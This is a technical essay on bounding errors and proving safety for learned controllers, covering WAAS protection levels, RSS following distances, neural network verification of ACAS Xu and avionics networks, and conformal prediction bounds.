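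Engineers need more than a large dataset to choose σ for a probability of 1 in 10 million. According to another article in GPS World, hundreds or thousands of independent samples are enough to estimate a 95% limit, but the aviation limit corresponds to one event in 47.5 years of back-to-back approaches. Engineers therefore also have to analyse what could go wrong.

### Error data and fault analysis

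For WAAS, this analysis covers eight sources of error, from satellite clocks to reflected signals at the antenna. For each source, engineers write a threat model that describes the error in normal operation and the size and likelihood of faults that could affect one satellite or many. Each threat has a share of the total permitted risk, and the design is acceptable only if it keeps every threat within its share.

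Data on normal operation are plentiful, and one set covers all healthy GPS satellites from January 2013 to December 2016. Clock and orbit errors changed the measured distances by less than about 1.8 metres 95% of the time, and WAAS corrections reduce this to about 0.33 metres for satellites that WAAS stations observe well. Faults are much rarer, and the chapter lists five clock and orbit faults on GPS satellites from 2008 onwards. One clock jumped by the equivalent of 20 metres, and two others drifted by about a metre a minute for roughly an hour. Two satellites broadcast wrong orbits, one of which caused errors of more than 400 metres.

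A Gaussian wide enough to cover a 400-metre error would make the protection level too large to use. WAAS instead detects such faults and either corrects the error or warns aircraft not to use the satellite, so the Gaussian has to cover only what the detectors might miss. The engineers also plan for faults that GPS has never had, such as broadcasting faulty clock and orbit data for several satellites at once, because this has happened on Russia's GLONASS system. A monitor for one kind of signal distortion has never tripped in the lifetime of WAAS.

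WAAS uses a large Kalman filter to estimate the satellites' orbits and clock errors. The filter has been very accurate in service, but it is complex and nobody has exhaustively analysed how it could fail, so WAAS treats it as untrusted. A much simpler monitor applies the filter's corrections to measurements from the ground stations and examines the errors that remain. It then broadcasts the smallest of fourteen standard error limits that meets the required probability, or marks the satellite unusable if none does. The safety case therefore doesn't depend on proving the filter correct, which makes this design especially relevant to learned controllers.

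Ionospheric error is harder to bound. On one quiet day, nearly every measurement over North America showed about 8 metres of vertical delay. The next day, during a severe disturbance, the delay ranged from almost nothing to more than 20 metres between places less than 5 degrees apart. WAAS has storm detectors that compare the measurements with a simple model of the ionosphere. When the match is poor, they raise the error bounds so far that vertical guidance becomes unavailable, though horizontal guidance remains. They keep the bounds raised for a while after conditions seem to recover. The bounds also grow near the edge of the network, where a disturbance could fall between stations.

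All this makes the bound much wider than ordinary errors would require. WAAS vertical errors are typically below 1.2 metres 95% of the time. A Gaussian fitted to that figure alone would give a protection level of about 3.3 metres, a tenth of the LPV-200 alert limit. Inside GNSS's *FAA Publishes WAAS Performance Standard, LPV Approach Procedures* reported that no vertical error observed since the service began had exceeded 12 metres. The extra width covers storms and undetected faults, and aviation can tolerate it because the alert limits are wide enough to accommodate it.

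Researchers have proposed protection levels for networks that locate runways in camera images. A Gaussian overbound is easy to compute for such a network. Listing the threats is harder because a network's mistakes often have no known physical cause, unlike the eight sources of GPS error.

### The minimum following distance

A car following another has a different problem, because its safety depends on what the other driver does next. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of rules for Mobileye called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), based on the legal duty of care. No car can guarantee that it will never be in an accident, since others may drive into it, but it can drive so that it never causes one. A car behind another in the same lane must therefore keep enough distance to stop in time even if the car in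 front brakes hard.

Let the rear car travel at speed v_r and the front car at v_f. The front car suddenly brakes at its hardest, b_f. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and in the worst case it is accelerating at a during that time, so it covers

v_r ρ + ½ a ρ²

and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_r, and needs a further (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) to stop. The front car moves forward v_f²/(2b_f) before it stops. The gap must make up the difference:

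d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if the result is negative. The proof assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front one. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is then always the slower, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The smallest gap therefore occurs either at the start or at the end, and checking those two moments is enough.

Whenever the gap falls below d, the rear car must brake at b_r or harder after its response time, until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. A car that starts at a safe distance and follows this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof of this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

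Take two cars at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and an acceleration of 3 m/s² during the response. If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 4 m/s² and the front car might brake at 8, the required gap is

15 + 0.4 + 124 − 56.3 ≈ 83 metres

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

| Case | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Rear car brakes at 4 m/s², front car at 8 | 83 m |
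| Same, but the front car is 1 m/s slower and 2 m closer than measured | 89 m |
| Same as the first case, but the rear car manages only 3 m/s² | 125 m |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 21 m |

The sensing errors add less than 6 metres. Giving the rear car the same brakes as the front car removes 62 metres, and a shortfall of 1 m/s² in the rear car's braking adds 41 metres. An error in the front car's measured speed would have to be nearly 15 m/s to add that much. Halving the sensing error would therefore gain little here, and a manufacturer would do better to establish how hard its own car can brake. This holds only while perception detects the front car, because otherwise there is no measured distance to compare with d.

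### Sensing errors in the RSS proposal

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat measurement errors differently from missed objects. They accept rough measurements because affordable sensors cannot realistically locate a car 150 metres away to within 10 centimetres, though they can achieve an error of 10%, or 15 metres. They consider a sensing system good enough if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it leads to a driving decision at most ε worse than the one perfect sensing would have produced.

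By this standard, the direction of an error matters more than its size. In their example, a car travelling at 30 metres per second is 150 metres behind a stopped vehicle. If the vehicle is in the same lane, the car must immediately brake at 3 m/s², but if it is at the roadside, the car can carry on. A sideways error of 5 metres, only 3.3% of the distance, is enough to confuse the two cases. They therefore measure positions relative to the lanes.

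On safety, they argue that reasonable measurement errors are unlikely to matter, because a car designed for a comfortable ride stays well away from the minimum gap. This is the weakest part of their treatment, since it relies on how the driving software usually behaves and does not quantify the error. A manufacturer could easily replace this argument with an explicit allowance for error, like the 6 metres in the table.

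They spend more effort on gross mistakes, which are either a miss, when the system overlooks a dangerous situation, or a ghost, when it reports a danger that isn't there and the car brakes for no reason. Their target is at most one such mistake per billion hours. Testing for that directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, so they propose three independently engineered subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. If each has a probability of at most p of a miss in an hour, and the same for a ghost, then

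P(the vote is wrong) ≤ 6cp²

where c measures dependence. For fully independent subsystems c is 1, and it grows if they tend to fail together. With p = 1 in 100,000 and c = 1, the limit is 0.6 per billion hours, which meets the target. They conclude that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to test the subsystems separately.

That figure is optimistic. If a subsystem runs for 100,000 hours without a mistake, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is below about 3 in 100,000, and the formula then gives 5.4 per billion. Three times as much data would solve this. The value of c is harder to establish. The target fails once c exceeds about 1.7, but measuring c directly requires seeing two subsystems fail together, which at these rates happens about once in 10 billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely instead on a physical argument. They point out that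 bad weather affects cameras but not radar, while stray metal objects can cause errors in radar but not cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but a camera tends to miss objects in fog while lidar reports false ones. This argument is plausible, but it is not evidence that c is below 1.7.

### Friction, slopes and braking

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examined how uncertainty in the formula's physical quantities affects the following distance. They also found a case that the formula misses. If the rear car has much better brakes than the front one, it may run into the front car while both are braking, even though it needs less distance to stop. The formula compares only the cars' final positions, so a gap can satisfy it even if the rear car would have to pass through the front car before coming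 to rest behind it.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 25 metres per second with a response time of 0.5 seconds. The rear car may accelerate at 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, before braking at 1 g, and the front car brakes at 0.3 g. The original formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car gains 0.74 metres on the front car during the response time and another 0.63 metres before slowing to the front car's speed, so it needs a gap of about 1.4 metres. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover such cases. The correction is small, but a formula described as provably safe should not allow a collision under its own assumptions.

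Uncertainty about braking has a much greater effect. Braking force cannot exceed the coefficient of friction μ times the force pressing the car onto the road, so on a downhill slope of angle θ a car can slow at no more than

g(μ cos θ − sin θ)

On ice with μ = 0.1, a 10% downhill gradient reduces the available braking deceleration to zero, and no following distance is enough. Bends also reduce braking, because turning uses some of the available grip, and so can worn tyres, hot brakes or a puddle. The two cars may also be on different surfaces, for instance if the front car brakes on a cleared wheel track while the rear car's tyres are on ice beside it.

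Koopman and colleagues calculated the safe following distance for two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, using a grid of braking abilities. The distance is 40.5 metres if the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car is limited to 1 g, but 727 metres if the rear car may manage only 0.05 g and the front car has no limit. A car that always used the worst figure would be safe, but nobody would want to use it. Yet picking a milder "worst case" that holds only most of the time, they write, "simply buries the problem". Similarly, they argue that some small chance always remains that a run of bad sensor readings will cause a crash, and that a car has to react too quickly to remove that chance by averaging more readings.

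Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small regions, such as flat dry road or icy hill, and proving a following distance for the worst case within each. All the uncertainty then lies in the car's judgement of which region it is in. This would allow short gaps on dry roads without giving up the proof, but the car would also have to estimate friction and the condition of its own brakes, which they suggest testing occasionally during a drive. They leave the mathematics of switching between regions to future work, so their argument includes the probability of misjudging the region but does not give it a value.

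Intel, which employed Weast and owned Mobileye at the time, paid for the research behind their paper as part of a joint project to test and improve RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already conceded part of the point. They wrote that the braking figures could differ for wet, icy and snowy roads, and that regulation should set them because more cautious figures make the car less useful. For example, the 83-metre gap would become 139 metres if the rear car had to assume unlimited braking by the car in front.

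### IEEE 2846 and the choice of assumptions

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022 by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), applies to models used in the safety-related decisions of automated vehicles. According to IEEE's working group, it defines, for a set of driving scenarios, the minimum assumptions that these models must make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users. One such assumption is how hard the car in front might brake.

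The list of assumptions does not include their values. A companion document, IEEE (2024), describes ways to find these values, update them as a situation develops and check them against the model's output. Two manufacturers could therefore consider the same list and choose different values. In the 83-metre example, a manufacturer that assumed the front car would brake at no more than 6 m/s², instead of 8, would set a following distance of only 64 metres. The working group warns that following the companion document does not guarantee the safety of the whole system.

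### Guarantees with and without a probability

Protection levels and RSS distances guarantee nothing if their stated assumptions fail. An ionospheric disturbance unlike any in the threat models could push the position error past the protection level without warning. A lorry that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any assumed braking limit allows, and the car behind may hit it despite having kept the required distance.

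A protection level comes with an estimate of how often the actual position error will exceed it. The permitted probability, 1 in 10 million per approach, covers both large ordinary errors and undetected faults, so an authority can compare it with the severity of the outcome. The estimate is only as accurate as the threat models behind it, which engineers can revise as faults and ionospheric storms occur.

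The RSS proof has no such figure. The target of one mistake per billion hours covers misses and ghosts in perception, but not cases where another car brakes harder than assumed. A regulator that accepted 8 m/s² would be deciding that a following driver need not allow for harder braking. That would determine who is to blame for a crash, but not how often crashes happen. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets an emergency stop ahead once in 1,000 hours and that one such stop in 100 exceeds 8 m/s². The assumption then fails once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times as often as the perception target allows. Better sensors would not reduce this failure rate, although not every failure would cause a collision.

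## The case for proving worst-case safety of the learned controller itself

The WAAS engineers treat their Kalman filter as untrusted and check its output with something simpler. Some researchers and avionics manufacturers instead want to analyse the neural network itself and prove that no input within stated limits can lead to an accident.

Their argument depends on a trained network being a fixed function. Nobody can predict exactly what training will produce, but the weights stop changing once it ends. The network is then a long calculation made of additions, multiplications and one simple operation per neuron. An analyst who has the weights can calculate limits on its output for a whole region of inputs at once, including inputs nobody has tried.

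Testing cannot prove worst-case safety, because each test covers only one combination of input values. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, has networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical component from 400 or more input values. Testing every combination of just two settings per input would take at least 2⁴⁰⁰ runs, a number with 121 digits, and would still miss the values in between.

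Cofer (2023), who works at Collins, makes this case in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Aviation software normally has to pass tests that exercise every part of the code, and its developers must trace each part to a requirement. A network passes the tests too easily, since almost any input runs through nearly all of its code, and tracing is irrelevant because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. Neither check can reveal whether training has introduced unintended behaviour. For networks with a few well-defined numerical inputs, Cofer thinks manufacturers can fill that gap with formal methods, which prove properties of software mathematically. He would support such networks up to assurance level A, but he excludes networks that process images.

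### From a box of estimates to a verdict

A vehicle simple enough to analyse by hand shows the steps of such a proof. Let x be its distance from the line in metres and s = x + e the estimate, with a sensing error e of at most 0.5 metres. A network with two neurons computes how far to move back towards the line at each step:

correction = R(s + 1) − R(s − 1) − 1,  with  R(z) = max(0, z)

R is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the most common operation in modern networks, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. This network moves the vehicle by the estimated distance, but never by more than 1 metre. Suppose the vehicle starts 2 to 3 metres from the line and the taxiway narrows ahead, so that after two steps any position 1.2 metres or more from the line is in the failure set.

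The analyst begins with the box of possible estimates, from 1.5 to 3.5 metres. The correction is exactly 1 metre for every estimate in that box, so the vehicle is 1 to 2 metres from the line after one step. The estimates then lie between 0.5 and 2.5 metres, and the correction lies between 0.5 and 1 metre. Subtracting the smallest correction from the largest distance gives 1.5 metres, which is in the failure set.

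That result does not show that the vehicle is unsafe, because the correction is as small as 0.5 metres only when the vehicle is 1 metre away, not 2. The analyst therefore splits the failed region in two and checks each half. A vehicle between 1 and 1.5 metres away receives a correction of at least 0.5 metres, so it ends no more than 1 metre from the line. A vehicle between 1.5 and 2 metres away has an estimate of at least 1 metre, so it moves by the full metre and also ends within 1 metre. Both halves pass, with a safety margin of 0.2 metres. If the failure set had started at 0.9 metres, no amount of splitting would have helped, because the vehicle could actually have reached it.

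Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, describe the same procedure for learned perception. Here the first box contains images, namely every image that differs from the observed one by at most δ. Bounding the network's output over that box gives a limit η on the error in the estimate. For a vehicle with linear dynamics and a steering law that multiplies the estimate by K, the set of reachable states then grows according to

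Xₖ₊₁ = (A + BK)Xₖ ⊕ (−BK)[−η, η] ⊕ EW

where ⊕ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. The first term moves the current set forward, the second adds the effect of all permitted sensing errors, and the third adds outside disturbances W. The vehicle is safe over the chosen period if none of these sets touches the failure set.

The calculation assumes that the network is exactly right on a clean image. Without that assumption, η limits only how much the estimate can change when the image is disturbed, and the network's ordinary error must be added to η. A network that is 2 metres wrong on a clean image and provably varies by no more than 0.2 metres can still be 2.2 metres wrong. Wang, Huang and their co-authors acknowledge that bounding the ordinary error is generally very difficult. They also demonstrated the two halves of the method separately, because of limits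 on efficiency and available examples. For the image half, they used a small network that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even.

### Relaxing and splitting a neuron

Bounding the output is easy with two neurons but hard with thousands. When a neuron's input can be either negative or positive, an exact analysis has to treat the two signs as separate cases, and n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

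Verification tools avoid most of these combinations by relaxing the neuron, which means enclosing its graph between straight lines. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between −1 and 3. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, where the outputs are 0 and 3:

R(z) ≤ 0.75(z + 1)

The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. At z = 0, the upper line allows an output of 0.75 although the true output is 0. The relaxation is sound, but every such neuron adds some excess, which later layers can magnify.

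A cruder method records only that the neuron's output lies between 0 and 3. The lines give tighter bounds because they relate the output to the input. If the next layer computes R(z) − z, combining the two ranges gives a result anywhere from −3 to 4. With the lines, the result is at most 0.75(z + 1) − z = 0.75 − 0.25z, which never exceeds 1, and it is at least 0 because R(z) ≥ z. These bounds equal the true range, 0 to 1.

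The tool α,β-CROWN carries lines like these through the network and adjusts their slopes to tighten the final bound. If the bound is still too loose, it splits neurons into a negative and a positive case. In each case the neuron's graph is a straight line, so that neuron's relaxation error disappears. Splitting the input region can work just as well for a network with few inputs, but with thousands of inputs there are too many directions to split.

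### The ACAS Xu networks

The ACAS Xu system tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its designers calculated the best advice for each situation beforehand and stored it in a large table. Other researchers then trained neural networks to reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space.

This early prototype has 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous commands and nine values of the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible commands, which are to do nothing or to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

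In 2017 Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three co-authors published the solver Reluplex and used it to check the networks against ten properties. One property requires a network to command a turn when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each check.

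These properties cover one run of one network, but not how the aircraft moves afterwards or what the networks command a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole loop. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft responded to every command immediately, and the intruder flew straight at constant speed. They defined a near collision as the two aircraft coming within 500 feet (152 metres) of each other horizontally at the same altitude.

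Bak and Tran worked backwards from near-collisions. They divided the near-collision states into about 1.27 million small sets and calculated which states could have led to each set one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier states to check whether the networks would have issued the command needed to reach the set. Repeating this step either leaves no possible earlier states, which proves that the set is unreachable, or leads back to a starting state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart. They rounded each state to a grid before passing it to the network, so there are finitely many possible inputs and trying all of them amounts to a proof.

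The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed the cases on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks turned it back into that path. In another, the command switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, as the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Those angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

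A network can therefore issue commands that are each reasonable in their situation but together lead to a collision. Checking a list of input-output properties can expose a bad network, but it cannot prove that the aircraft stays out of the failure set.

Near-collisions were rare in simulation. An earlier evaluation of the networks used 1.5 million simulated encounters, including sensor noise, and estimated the probability of a near-collision at about 1 in 10,000. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of the same size under their own ideal assumptions. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained about 17 near-collisions. With the aircraft converging in altitude, all 150 million runs together produced only about seven. In those runs the avoiding aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, but the backward search found a near-collision at 964. Bak and Tran also criticise the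 usual measure of success, which compares the number of near-collisions with and without the system. A system can do well on that measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

Bak and Tran did prove that the system with rounding is safe for part of the operating range, when the avoiding aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server. The result has little practical use, since even the bottom of that range is faster than airliners normally cruise. But the method could be useful for certification, as they suggest, because a manufacturer could install the rounding step in the aircraft, and the proof would then apply to the software used in flight.

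The proof leaves out sensing error. An earlier analysis of a simpler system, Horizontal CAS, used a method that can include sensor uncertainty and pilot delay. Even with both aircraft's speeds fixed, it required 227 hours of processor time and 74 million regions. For the same speeds, Bak and Tran's method took about a minute with the larger ACAS Xu networks, but it assumed perfect sensors.

Collins ran similar single-moment checks on a Boeing collision-avoidance network. Cofer reports that the network always turned the aircraft away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. The analysis also showed that the network failed to turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance, a behavior nobody had intended.

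### ForMuLA and the bound on generalisation error

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins examined this kind of evidence in a project called Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), which reported in April 2023. The test case was a network that uses sensor measurements taken over time to estimate the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Maintenance staff on the ground use its output to decide when to service the part.

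Collins also entered this problem in the verification competition, with three convolutional networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters and 400 to 800 inputs. The competition version includes three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate must stay within limits when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate must move in the expected direction when inputs shift by 5% to 20%.
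- If-then rules: when the inputs lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range.

The first two apply around individual points drawn at random from the test data, so a proof at one point does not cover the space between points. The if-then rules can cover wider regions.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* claims that formal methods can be used to assess a network's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour for a set of key certification objectives from EASA's draft guidance on machine learning. It recommends no particular tool and concludes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger problems. Collins had more ambitious aims, which Cofer says included having formal methods recognised as an anticipated means of compliance, a way for an applicant to meet EASA's objectives.

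The project gives good evidence that an authority will consider such proofs. It is less informative about learned controllers, because the estimator does not steer anything. A wrong estimate may delay a repair, but it does not affect the next measurement a second later.

Collins later extended the approach from local properties to the whole input space. *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods* (Clavière, 2025) describes a way to prove a limit on generalisation error, a network's error on inputs outside its training data. Engineers usually estimate this error statistically, with a stated confidence. Clavière instead divides the input space into regions and uses a solver to try to prove that the error stays below a threshold everywhere in each region. Where the proof fails, the method adds data and divides the region further, using rules of thumb to keep the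 amount of new data small.

Smaller regions can tighten the bound on a network's error. Suppose the correct output at the centre of a region is 10, the correct output changes by at most 2 per unit of input, and the region extends 0.5 units either way. The correct output then lies between 9 and 11. If a solver proves that the network's output lies between 9.5 and 10.8, this guarantees only that the error is at most 1.8. In a region half as wide, the correct output lies between 9.5 and 10.5. If the network's output there lies between 9.8 and 10.4, the error is at most 0.9, which would satisfy a threshold of 1.

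When the network estimates a vehicle's state, a limit of this kind is a proven sensing-error bound. It would replace an assumption in the method of Wang, Huang and their co-authors, who had to assume perfect accuracy on undisturbed inputs. But to prove the limit, engineers need to know the correct output wherever they divide a region, and this way of proving it is meant for low-dimensional inputs with clearly defined ranges. It suits a network that replaces a table or a slow calculation, because engineers can compute as many correct answers as they need. Clavière demonstrated it on a neural network that performs an avionics function.

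The networks that are easiest to prove safe are often the ones that manufacturers need least. Cofer notes that in applications such as ACAS Xu, alternatives to machine learning already exist and the network only saves memory or computing time. Networks offer the most in perception, which he calls the "hardest to verify" because the networks are large and their requirements are difficult to write.

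### Stability certificates and road vehicles

Proofs about a loop usually cover a limited number of steps, and the reachable set can grow with each one. A Lyapunov function, such as the energy-like function V in the stability proof by Yin and colleagues, avoids this problem. Researchers now train a network to serve as V, and a verification tool then checks that

V(next x) < V(x)  for every state x with  c₁ < V(x) < c₂

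The states that satisfy the condition on the right form a ring around the target. If V falls everywhere in the ring and the state stays in the region the tool has checked, the state cannot leave through the outer edge.

The 2026 verification competition included this test for a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The task has six state variables and a network of only 275 parameters. To keep the problem simple for the tools, its designers replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to the approximation, and engineers would need to bound its error separately before relying on the result for a real aircraft. In another set of tasks, the tools check safety certificates for systems with two to six state variables. They have to show, for every state within set limits, that the certified region meets the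 safety constraints and that the system never leaves it.

These certificates assume that the controller receives the true state. If it receives only a sensor's output, an estimator has to reconstruct the rest, and V must account for the estimation error as well as the state. A problem with six variables then has twelve. Dividing each variable into ten intervals would produce a trillion boxes instead of a million. Better tools use far fewer boxes, but the extra variables still make the proof much harder.

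Yang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that methods for certifying a network's predictions against malicious changes to its input had been developed separately from the control systems that use those predictions. They propose an approach for autonomous vehicles that certifies the control as well. Wang, Weng and Daniel (2020), in *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, had already combined network certification with robust control theory for a network that computes the command. They give a sufficient condition for the state and the command to stay within their limits while an adversary keeps disturbing the network's input by a bounded amount.

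An alternative is to compute the bounds while the system is running. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a controller that calculates a guaranteed minimum value for each action, given the possible error in its input, and uses these minimums to choose a robust action. This makes decisions more cautious, but guaranteeing an action's minimum value does not prove that the vehicle stays out of the failure set.

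An adaptive cruise controller illustrates what a closed-loop proof for a car can cover. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe a network with five layers of 20 neurons that sets a car's acceleration. The car travels at about 30 metres per second, at least 79 metres behind another car, which suddenly slows at about 2 m/s². The tools have to prove that for the next 5 seconds the gap never falls below

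10 + 1.4 × (the following car's speed)

This guarantee holds for every starting state in the given ranges, but the task is easy. Under the benchmark's equations, a car that held its speed would still be about 67 metres behind after 5 seconds, and the requirement at that speed is 52 metres. A car that accelerated steadily would break the rule only above roughly 0.9 m/s². The proof therefore rules out a network that speeds up towards the braking car, but it doesn't test whether the network can brake in time.

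The network in this task also receives exact measurements. The slack of about 15 metres would cover small sensing errors. If the measured gap could be 3 metres too large and the measured speed 0.5 m/s too low, checking the rule on measured values would require an extra 3 + 1.4 × 0.5 = 3.7 metres. But the errors would also change the network's commands, so the tools would have to repeat the proof with a larger box of inputs.

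### What verification tools could handle in 2025 and 2026

Two annual competitions show the progress of verification tools. One tests them on networks alone and the other on networks in a control loop. For the first, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 edition had thirteen tools and 30 sets, with networks of a hundred to 138 million parameters. The following selection of 2026 problems shows how the tasks change with network size.

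| Problem | Parameters | Inputs | What the tools must check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | V falls throughout a ring of states |
| Safety certificates | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | The system stays in a safe region, for all states within limits |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | The right command over a range of encounters |
| Bearing life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | Limited change near chosen points, and if-then rules |
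| Indoor camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | The same label after a tiny camera movement |
| Photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The same label after changes to one or more pixels |

The tools check smaller regions for larger networks. For the smallest networks, they check all states within set limits. In the indoor-camera problems, they check camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. An aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second covers that distance in two millionths of a second. The largest network in the competition is therefore a poor guide to the largest learned controller that anyone could certify. One set of problems comes from the taxiing network of Katz, Corso and colleagues, but it replaces the camera with their image generator, which leaves only four inputs.

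In the main part of the competition, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. This rate does not carry over to problems from industry, because the people who propose the competition problems choose their difficulty and the time limits are short. In another test, with its developers' standard settings and a limit of 1,000 seconds, the tool left about 5% of 60,000 image problems unsolved, although the networks had been trained to make verification easier. For one of the six networks, it left 14% unsolved.

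The tools also make mistakes, and eight of the thirteen gave at least one answer that the organisers classed as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN and one other tool had a single such answer each, while the fourth-placed tool had 94. The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had none, even though its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. Some disagreements come from rounding, since many proofs assume exact arithmetic and computers use a limited number of digits. A program can therefore be unsound even if the method it implements is sound. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions should eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program could check, and an authority would have good reason to want such proofs too.

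Progress on control loops is slower. The closed-loop competition used the same twelve problems in 2024 and 2025, with five tools in 2025. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) again covers twelve problems, with four tools. The controllers are small. For example, the cruise controller has 100 neurons, and the controller that parks a simulated vehicle has a single layer of 500. In the parking problem, the starting position varies by only 5 centimetres in each direction, and the proof covers 10 seconds.

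In all of these loops, the network receives the vehicle's state directly. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define the category as feedforward networks whose input is the state of the vehicle or machine they control. For a camera-based controller, every step of the same calculation would also have to include the perception network, with its thousands of inputs and its errors.

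## The case for statistical bounds with a stated confidence

To prove a worst-case bound on the perception error of a controller that steers by camera, an analyst would need to describe every image the camera could record, including those with glare, standing water or dirt on the lens. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) argues that such bounds may be impossible to obtain without "strong and often unrealistic assumptions". Even a known bound could be too large to use. If a network can mistake a nearby road for the runway, its largest error is hundreds of metres, which no steering law can tolerate.

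Supporters of statistical bounds measure the network's errors over many runs and find a limit that future errors will exceed with at most a stated probability. They then use that limit, instead of the true maximum, as the worst case in an ordinary reachability calculation.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose the limit without assuming that the errors follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution. Engineers make N calibration runs in which they know the vehicle's true state. They score each run, usually by its largest sensing error, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. For a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the score at position

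⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 runs and a miss rate of 5%, the bound is the 95th smallest score.

The guarantee comes from ranking the runs by score. Suppose the vehicle makes one more run and all 100 runs are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely. The new run's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 100th. It exceeds the bound only if it is among the five highest, which has a probability of 5%. Engineers score each run as a whole because independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but successive images within a run are not, since each image depends on where the previous estimate steered the vehicle.

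The 5% is an average over all the conditions in the calibration runs. If one run in 20 takes place at night, the bound could fail on every night run and still meet the guarantee. It is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set with too few bad runs gives a bound that is too small. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) includes a formula for the set an engineer actually has. With confidence 1 − δ, a set of c runs gives a coverage of at least

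1 − α − √(ln(2/δ) / 2c)

For 1,500 runs, a miss rate of 5% and 95% confidence in the set, the guaranteed coverage is 91.5% instead of 95%.

The guarantee also applies only to the controller used in the calibration runs. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that changing a system's safety margins changes its control policy, which can change the distribution of later errors. An engineer who measures a bound and then retunes the steering law to tolerate errors of that size may therefore have to calibrate again.

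### How much data a small probability needs

The position in the sorted list cannot exceed N, so a miss rate of α needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration runs. With exactly that number, the bound is the largest error observed. A miss rate of 1 in 10 million, the risk that WAAS allows per approach, needs 9,999,999 runs.

Even then, the bound could easily be too small, because all N calibration errors may fall below the level that future errors exceed with probability α. The chance of this is (1 − α)ᴺ, which is about 37% for the minimum number of runs. Reducing it to 5% takes about 3/α runs. The same equation gives the standard rule that after n independent trials with no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

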